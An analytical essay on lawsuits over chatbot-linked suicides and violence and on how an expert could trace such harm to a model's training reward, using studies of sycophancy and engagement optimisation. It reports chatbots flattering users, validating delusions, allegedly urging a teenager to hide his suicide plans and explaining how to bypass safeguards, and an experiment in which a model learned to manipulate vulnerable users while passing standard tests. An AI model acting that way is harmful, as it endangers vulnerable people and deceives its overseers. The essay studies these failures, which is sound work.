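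The free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's First Amendment analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* "cursory". I think the criticism is fair. Users read a chatbot's messages as language, and it isn't obvious why their right to receive those messages should depend on whether a person wrote them.

Conway also held that Character.AI was a product, but only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Design must therefore again be separated from content, although here one company is responsible for both. A character's repeated claims to be human are arguably a defect, but its declaration of love is harder to classify because it is an expression that the design made convincing.

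The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and he died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025), written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, blames outputs, missing safeguards, features and an objective.

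The strongest allegation about causation concerns one of ChatGPT's outputs. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that somebody would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If that is accurate, a jury could reasonably conclude that a different answer might have led his family to intervene. This argument does not depend on what OpenAI had trained the model to maximise.

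The lawyers also allege that OpenAI could have ended the conversations. By March 2025, Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning. ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, and OpenAI's software checked messages for signs of self-harm. But that software rated the risk in his last photograph at 0%, so a rule that ended conversations automatically would have had to rely on his earlier messages.

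The failure may be partly due to how OpenAI tested the model, GPT-4o. According to the complaint, it scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions that used single questions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used longer conversations. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that some safeguards might not work in long conversations. The family's lawyers say the company cut months of safety testing to a week to launch before Google. All this supports a claim of carelessness, but it points to haste and poor testing as the cause of the failure rather than a wish to keep Adam talking.

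They blame a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default, human-sounding expressions of empathy, constant availability, and sycophancy. The complaint quotes OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". However, OpenAI was describing an update from late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died, so the admission is poor evidence about the version he used.

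#### The evidence of an engagement objective

The family's main evidence of an engagement objective is a series of changes to OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT's behaviour.

| Date | Rule, as the complaint quotes or describes it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but do not "change or quit the conversation" |
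| February 2025 | Self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content; instead, take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm |

The lawyers argue that OpenAI stopped treating refusal as the right response because refusals shortened conversations. The instruction not to quit the conversation fits that explanation, but it also fits a concern for suicidal users, since a crisis line volunteer doesn't hang up when a caller mentions suicide. The complaint also overstates the 2022 rule by describing it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The words it quotes cover content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a boy who says he feels hopeless is not necessarily asking for that.

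Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If ChatGPT did what the family alleges, it broke those rules. The rules don't show whether the training rewarded something that conflicted with them or just failed to teach the model to follow them.

Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, and the lawyers connect this to the February change. But he might also have confided in the chatbot more because his depression was getting worse. The May 2024 change came before he began using ChatGPT regularly, so there is no earlier period of similar use for comparison.

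OpenAI's finances also complicate the claim. Adam paid a flat monthly price for his subscription, so longer conversations raised OpenAI's computing costs but not his bill. Heavy use could still have made OpenAI money by keeping him subscribed. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT would act like a friend for people who wanted that, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". His denial is no better proof than Zuckerberg's denials about Instagram, and OpenAI's internal tests would be more informative than public statements.

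Even if OpenAI had the objective the family describes, the rule about staying in the conversation might have helped more people than it hurt. Suppose 1,000 suicidal teenagers use a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide, and ten die. If the same teenagers use a chatbot that keeps talking, eight die, including three who would have lived with the first. The company could argue that its rule was reasonable because it prevented two deaths overall. The three families could still prove that the rule was a but-for cause of their children's deaths.

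### Later deaths

Zane Shamblin's parents sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had caused their 23-year-old son's mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Several other families and users also sued. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 California cases, including the Raines', and halted most proceedings until the court system assigned a judge to run them together (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, *Order Re*, 2026).

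The lawyers who requested the grouping blamed the same five features for harm in eight cases: memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement", and availability at all hours. The Raines' lawyers, from a different firm, use the same list almost word for word. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the death of Alice Carrier, has the same seven legal claims as the Raines' complaint. Lawyers often reuse each other's wording, and the cases may well have a common cause. But the repetition doesn't add evidence about what happened to a particular user. That evidence has to come from the conversations and the person's life.

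Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls. His father alleges that ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. According to the lawsuit, when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

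Mathias's lawyers argue that the dark philosophical messages were meant to deepen his engagement. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. That count shows that the sessions kept returning to one theme, but it doesn't show an engagement objective, because a model trained only to answer questions about ancient philosophy would also use those words often. The alleged failure to respond to a direct question about suicide is much better evidence against OpenAI, but it concerns a missing safeguard rather than an engagement objective.

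#### When a user kills someone else

In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate is suing in state court and Soelberg's in federal court.

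These two estates face different problems of causation. Soelberg's estate can argue that ChatGPT made a user ill, as in the suicide cases. Adams's estate must also persuade a court that her son's crime did not break the chain of causation between OpenAI's conduct and her death. The families in the Buffalo case lost on this point. Her estate has a stronger case than they did if ChatGPT agreed with her son's delusions about her, because that would have made the danger to her easier to foresee.

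In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on the overlap between the federal and state cases, not on whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that the harm was not foreseeable. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of that argument depends partly on what he typed. Unlike a publisher, which never hears from most of its readers, a chatbot company receives every message, and a court may have to decide whether the company knew about a warning that only a computer had processed.

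### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but they used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. They say the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. As in the states' case against Meta, they can win on deception without proving what made a particular child ill. Their evidence includes the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app (12 and over, or 13 and over), guardrails that users could easily get round, and warnings from whistleblowers.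 The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states come closest to blaming an objective when they discuss ChatGPT's tone. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed it to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. But OpenAI could have ended up with an agreeable chatbot without trying to increase use. If people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, a model trained on those ratings will learn to flatter, even if nobody at the company measures how long they stay. The objective would then be user approval rather than engagement. This difference matters little for a deception claim, but it matters a good deal for proving which decision caused a death.

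Some of the states' demands have little to do with either objective. They include limits on developing self-improving AI models, unless the developer can show that the models share human values.

The table compares what the main lawsuits blame.

| Lawsuit | Output | Missing safeguard | Feature | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Messages in which a character posed as a real person or a lover | Release to teenagers despite known risks | Realistic characters and memory | A design meant to manipulate users |
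| Raine | Advice to keep his plans hidden | No automatic end to dangerous conversations | Memory, simulated empathy, sycophancy | Engagement and session length |
| Habib | Messages romanticising death | No end to the conversation and no alert | The role of a philosophy mentor | Deeper engagement |
| Eight states | Dangerous medical advice and support for delusions | Guardrails that users could easily get round | Agreeableness and simulated compassion | More trust and more use |

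### OpenAI's defences

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product. The family's complaint supports part of this, because it quotes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

A jury could draw either conclusion from that message. It suggests that ChatGPT did not start his illness, and perhaps that he would have died anyway. But he had lived with those thoughts for about five years and died within months of confiding in a chatbot. His lawyers, unlike K.G.M.'s, have an earlier period to compare with. They could use his medical and school records and his family's memories to see whether he was already getting worse in the summer of 2024.

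OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines' lawyers reply that it often gave no warning and was built to keep talking even after warning him. If the number is right, it undermines any claim that OpenAI provided no safeguard. It also suggests that the system detected the danger each time, and jurors may ask why it kept offering a referral that wasn't working. Messaging his parents might have been more effective, although it would have meant revealing private conversations.

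A third defence is misuse. OpenAI said that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm, and forbade bypassing its protections. The R Street Institute argues that courts should consider whether a user repeatedly and deliberately defeated meaningful safeguards. In California, such conduct normally reduces damages in proportion to the user's share of the fault. If jurors valued a claim at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user and 70% to the company, the company would pay $7 million. But courts expect less care from a child than from an adult, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT itself told Adam how to bypass its protections.

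OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would defeat the strict product liability claims. Under strict liability, a family must prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. By December 2026, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, and The San Francisco Focal called whether ChatGPT is a product one of the central legal questions. OpenAI could win this argument and still face negligence trials, as Meta did after Judge Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims against it. The families would have to prove causation under either theory.

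OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic and less likely to encourage emotional reliance than GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that the company launched ChatGPT for Teens a year later, with more guardrails and parental controls. OpenAI told the states that no system can be perfect. These changes to ChatGPT may show that a safer version was possible, but they don't establish that it would have saved any of the people in these lawsuits.

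#### How common the deaths would be anyway

Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He took a figure of about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT. The Raines' lawyers quote his estimate as an admission that there is an epidemic. But the calculation assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everybody else, so it can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that rate.

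A conversation about suicide shortly before a death is not enough to prove that the chatbot caused the death. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have many such conversations even if it made no difference. The content of the messages is much stronger evidence, particularly if one of them persuaded the person not to get help.

### Every output comes from some design choice

The R Street Institute objects that almost everything an AI system does reflects a design decision. This objection applies well to Conway's order in *Garcia*. She wrote that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but in the same sense, every chatbot conversation is possible only because of the design. If that were enough, a company would be liable whenever a reader became depressed over a true answer about a cancer diagnosis.

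R Street thinks AI companies could still be liable in some cases. It expects a developer that sells a chatbot as a companion to struggle to deny responsibility when people come to depend on it, and it considers a claim plausible if a company fails to activate crisis tools it had promised.

A family can answer the objection by naming a specific change and explaining how it would have altered what happened. Examples include ending a conversation after several messages about suicide and turning off memory for children. A chat log helps with both, since it shows when the conversation would have ended and which replies relied on something the chatbot had stored weeks earlier. If the family blames the engagement objective, the alternative is a model trained on a different objective, and neither Adam's chat log nor OpenAI's written rules can show how that model would have replied to him.

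## How to trace a harm to the objective a model was trained on

To find out how a ChatGPT trained on a different objective would have replied to Adam Raine, someone would have to train one or find an older version that comes close. AI companies make this kind of comparison whenever they choose which version of a model to release. Researchers have done it too, mostly on small models with simulated users.

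### From the reward to the harm

A claim against a training objective depends on a chain:

reward signal → training → learned behaviour → conversation → harm

A developer begins with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and trains it on examples of good replies. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message, a scoring system gives each one a rating, called the reward signal, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

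In this invented example, the 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she has skipped dinner all week. The reward is an expert's rating of the reply plus a weight times the chance that she gives it a thumbs-up.

| Reply | Expert's rating | Chance of a thumbs-up | Weight 0 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses concern and suggests telling her mother | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.80** | **0.86** | 0.92 |
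| Praises her willpower | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.77 | **1.04** |

At the highest weight, training favours the praise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that how much the model changes also depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the objective, because training usually penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting point.

A chatbot's training reward is calculated much like the score in a ranked feed. The feed applies its formula whenever a girl opens the app, but the chatbot's developer applies the reward during training, perhaps months before she types anything. She encounters the behavior the model learned, which may not be what the company wanted.

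Meta was unusually explicit about its objective for the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states that Meta's models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Meta couldn't measure during training whether a user would return the next day, so it trained separate reward models to stand in for users, mainly on annotators' judgements about which of two replies was more engaging. It also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes to select training examples.

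Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public increased engagement, but version 12 did not. Its replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on one reward model, yet people who used the characters used them 2.9% less in the A/B test. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well on the reward model but did not satisfy users. A plaintiff who had used version 12 could prove Meta's engagement objective from the company's own report and still struggle to show that the objective had kept her talking.

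A learned habit can also spread beyond the situation in which training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality favoured replies that mentioned these creatures over other replies to the same task. As the habit grew in Nerdy replies during training, it grew by nearly the same proportion in replies without that personality.

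The goblin habit was harmless, but an expert could use the same method to investigate a dangerous one, such as discouraging users from confiding in their families. She would check whether any reward signal had favoured such replies and whether they became more common during training. She could find a cause that nobody at the company had intended or written down.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

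On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. It believed the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

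OpenAI's explanation is better evidence of cause than an employee's worried message, because the company knew how it had trained both versions and had little reason to blame its own reward. But OpenAI called it an "early assessment". It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it thought each change "may have played a part". The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the improvement that followed how much the thumbs-up signal had mattered. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the update again without the signal and keep everything else the same.

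Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts.

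A company can pursue engagement through its choice of which model to launch, even if engagement isn't part of the training reward. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model on accuracy alone, and they differ slightly by chance. If it releases the one that brings people back most often, it has still selected for engagement. A plaintiff might therefore find better evidence of an engagement objective in the launch decision than in the training code.

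Adam Raine died before this update, HH, came out. After the rollback, ChatGPT returned to a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman said the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. If Adam was using GG in his last days, his family's lawyers need to know how OpenAI trained it, and HH's thumbs-up signal is only a clue to that. His earlier conversations would have been with even older versions.

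### Experiments that change the reward

Researchers can train several identical copies of a model, each on a different reward. Any difference in their behaviour beyond chance variation then comes from the reward.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on approval from simulated users. Some of these users, talking to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

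Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in test scores disappeared. A company therefore can't refute a vulnerable plaintiff's claim just by showing that its model did well on average. But another language model simulated the users, and the researchers designed the situations so that harmful encouragement would win users' approval. The experiment is good evidence that training on user approval can produce targeted harm, but weak evidence that it did so in any commercial chatbot.

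In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts preferred by simulated readers. The table gives results for the training method that also taught the models to predict readers' thoughts. The last column gives the probability of causation from the earlier formula, assuming the training caused the whole increase.

| Model and behaviour | Before training | After training | Share due to training |
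|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 65% |
| Llama, disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | None (it fell) |
| Qwen, encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 14% |
| Llama, encouraging unsafe behaviour | 0.98% | 1.37% | 28% |

El and Zou describe the first row as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but sounds more alarming than the same rise stated as about three posts in 100. The same objective made one model less truthful and the other more truthful, so an expert can't assume that a result from one company's model applies to another's. The comparison was with a model that had received no extra training, so it doesn't show whether training on some other objective would have caused part of the same change.

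*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Meta that is much closer to the GPT-4o case. The training signal was the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. The researchers chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3), and gave each version to randomly chosen users. Compared with the version at 0, the version at 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts and the version at 0.3 received 28% more. Both versions trained for hearts did worse on helpfulness and safety, as measured by Meta's own scoring models.

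When the chatbot was rewarded for hearts, it became more positive and "bubbly", and when hearts had too much weight, it learned to end messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. A reward based on approval could plausibly weaken a chatbot's response to a suicidal user in this way, even if nobody at the company wants that. But the safety scores rated the chatbot's replies, so a lower score doesn't show that anyone became ill.

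A reward can favour agreement even when it doesn't come from users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score replies for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another model had written the judge's instructions, some of which were to reward replies that avoided correcting a user who was wrong. For each of 20 qualities, the researchers trained one copy of a small model to show the quality and another to show its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and the second 36.93%. In every pair, the copy trained to show the quality did so more often, and the gap between the groups grew from 0.34 percentage points after ten training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. But the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce this result, and 20 qualities picked at random had effects in both directions.

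Few experiments have rewarded engagement itself. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports offline tests that predicted users' responses rather than observing them. Rewarding only longer messages from users increased predicted signs of distress and predicted dwelling on problems. Rewarding predicted long-term return barely changed even the predicted return. Rewards described as "engagement" can therefore have very different effects, as they can in a feed.

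#### Sycophancy before the reward

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' opinions, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. Many researchers came to blame human feedback for sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. At least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference training was already present before it began.

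This gives a defendant a strong but-for argument. If a model would have flattered the plaintiff just as much after supervised fine-tuning, the reward didn't cause the flattery. But an average over three small open models can't rule out a larger effect when a company rewards its model for winning its own users' approval, as OpenAI's experience suggests.

The answer may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 copies of models from different stages of training. Every base model already gave some weight to a wrong answer that the user suggested in the question. When a user only objected to their answer, base models mostly kept it, but every model with later training backed down more often. So a plaintiff has to specify what the chatbot did wrong before an expert can say which stage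 of training taught it that behavior.

### Three versions of one model

In this invented example, a company makes three versions of a chatbot that differ only in the reward used to train them. An expert gives each version the same 1,000 conversations, each cut off just before the chatbot's next reply. Each version writes the missing replies, and doctors who don't know which version wrote them count the harmful ones.

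| Version | Reward | Harmful replies | Extra, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experts' ratings | 20 | – |
| B | Experts' ratings and users' thumbs-up | 35 | 15 |
| C | Experts' ratings and whether the user writes again within ten minutes | 60 | 40 |

Version C gave harmful replies in 6% of conversations and version A in 2%. If repeated training runs give similar results, the reward for further messages can cause harmful replies. Showing this is part of proving general causation, but the plaintiff also needs evidence that such replies can make people ill, which this test doesn't measure.

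The formula for the probability of causation gives 40 / 60, or 67%, for a harmful reply from version C. The expert can improve on this estimate by comparing the versions' replies directly, because all three answered the same conversations. Suppose versions A and C both gave a harmful reply in 15 conversations, only C did in 45, and only A did in 5. Then A would have avoided 45 of C's 60 harmful replies, or 75%. The formula gives a lower figure because it subtracts the five conversations in which only A's reply was harmful.

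For specific causation, the expert should use the plaintiff's own conversation. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so one attempt with each version isn't enough. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models given the same request again switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at a common randomness setting and 7.8% at the lowest. Suppose the expert runs the plaintiff's conversation 100 times with each version, and C gives a harmful reply 80 times and A 10 times. The plaintiff received a harmful reply from C, and A would have had a 90% chance of giving her a harmless one.

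The plaintiff might have become ill anyway. If there is a 90% chance that the reward caused the harmful reply, and her doctors say there is a 50% chance that a harmless reply would have kept her well, the probability that the reward caused her illness is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. That is not enough for a verdict in her favor.

An expert for a vulnerable teenager should also test the model on conversations with people like her, because a random sample would contain few such conversations. If 2% of users are vulnerable, as in one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 20 of theirs. A model that harmed half of the vulnerable users and nobody else would have a harmful reply rate of only 1%.

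Longer conversations are harder to replay. By the time the plaintiff sent her last message, version C had written half of the conversation. Given that history, version A might continue in the same way, even though it would never have produced the history itself. The comparison would then understate the effect of the reward. The expert could start again from the plaintiff's first message, but once A replied differently, she might have written something else. A simulated user could supply her side, but jurors would have to believe that the simulation behaved as she would have.

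### The records a court would need

A plaintiff's expert can't make this comparison without the company's records.

| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Reward definitions and weights, with dates | What training favoured in the version the plaintiff used |
| Checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from each stage of training | When the behaviour appeared, and how an earlier copy would have replied |
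| Training data, settings and random seeds | Whether an expert can repeat the training with another reward |
| Evaluation results, including those for rejected versions | How the versions differed, and what the company knew |
| A/B tests and launch decisions | Whether the company chose a version because people used it more |
| Chat logs, with the model version, hidden instructions and stored memories behind each reply | What the plaintiff read, and what produced it |

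At least some companies create records like these. Nie and colleagues identify Meta's reward models by date, compare A/B results for successive releases, and track refusals, emojis and tone across 15 versions. They list no measure of how the model's replies affect users' health.

Chat logs need the extra details because a chatbot can change without new training. Late on the Sunday before the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation to reduce flattery. A user who wrote on Saturday and again on Monday morning could have had the same model with different instructions. Stored information about a user can matter even more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. That is more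 than twice the gap between their paired rewards, though they measured the two effects on different models.

#### The cost of retraining

Repeating all of a large model's training would be too expensive for almost any lawsuit. But if the disputed reward was used only in the last stage, the expert can start from the checkpoint saved before that stage. Han and colleagues used 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for one to two days to train a 70-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, that is about $18,000 to $37,000. Ten runs with each of two rewards would cost roughly $370,000 to $740,000, which thousands of plaintiffs could afford to share. The largest commercial models would cost more, and the expert would need to work inside the company or under strict confidentiality.

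#### Randomness between training runs

Two training runs with the same reward can produce noticeably different models. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times on each of two rewards and measured how far its actions depended on its written reasoning. The results were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with the first reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with the second. The spread among the first reward's runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards' averages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a similar problem in a larger model, whose accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

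Suppose the company in the invented example trains versions A and C twice more each. Version A, which gave 20 harmful replies the first time, gives 48 and 31, while version C, which gave 60, gives 35 and 52. Across all three runs, A averages 33 and C averages 49, so the difference shrinks from 40 to 16, and the two sets of results overlap. A lawyer who had seen only the first run of each version would have greatly overstated the effect of the reward.

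Some comparisons are informative despite randomness. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared ways of choosing the tests for training a model to write code. One kind of failure occurred 17.3% of the time with one set of tests and 49.0% with another, and the gap held across three runs. The gap was much smaller in the 20 pairs trained by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but all 20 favoured agreement, which would happen only about once in a million times if chance alone decided the direction of each. An expert needs several runs with each reward, and more when the effect is smaller.

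#### Several changes at once

OpenAI said that each change in its GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful replies in 1,000 with no changes, 25 with a thumbs-up reward, 24 with a new memory feature, and 60 with both. Removing either change from the final version would prevent more than half of the harmful replies, so each is a but-for cause of many of them. But an expert who tested the thumbs-up reward only on the old model would find just five extra harmful replies per 1,000 and might dismiss it. To test every combination of three changes, she would need eight versions of the model, and training each version five times would take 40 training runs.

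A plaintiff who blames the whole update doesn't need to separate the effects of its changes, because the company made all of them. She needs to do so only if she wants to prove that the objective in particular hurt her.

#### Deleted and inherited versions

If the company has deleted the version a plaintiff used, an expert can only approximate it. American companies generally have to keep relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a family may not suspect the chatbot until months after a death. In its account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept a copy.

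The effects of an old reward can also carry over into new models. By the time OpenAI traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward, it had already begun training GPT-5.5 on examples that contained many goblins. The new model never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. An expert who removed a reward only from the last round of training could therefore miss its effects from earlier rounds. The trials that switched off X's ranked feed had a similar problem, because users kept following the accounts the feed had led them to.

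### What carries over from social media

Companies' A/B tests have the same strengths and weaknesses for chatbots as for feeds. Meta's tests of its AI characters, for example, lasted only seven days, which is too short to detect most illness. Heavy use is just as hard to interpret for chatbots as it is for feeds. The MIT Media Lab, which studied ChatGPT users with OpenAI, found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, but described the link as a correlation rather than a cause.

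Chat logs can show what was said before a conversation ran long, which a record of hours can't. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. A lawyer could argue that a model trained for longer conversations would learn to express romantic interest. But romance might also come up more in conversations that were going to be long anyway, and only a comparison of differently trained models could show that rewarding longer conversations had encouraged it.

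The biggest difference from social media cases is that a family suing over a chatbot can rely on its harmful words, whereas K.G.M.'s lawyers could not rely on the posts she saw. An engagement objective that changes what the user reads is the hardest kind to sue over on Instagram, but it may be the easiest for a chatbot if an expert can show that training it with a different reward would have changed its words.

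The family still has to prove what effect the chatbot's words had. If the claim is that the chatbot kept a teenager talking until two in the morning, replaying her messages won't help much, because a replay can't measure lost sleep. Researchers would have to randomly assign real users to different versions of the chatbot and follow their health for months, as they would with a social media feed.
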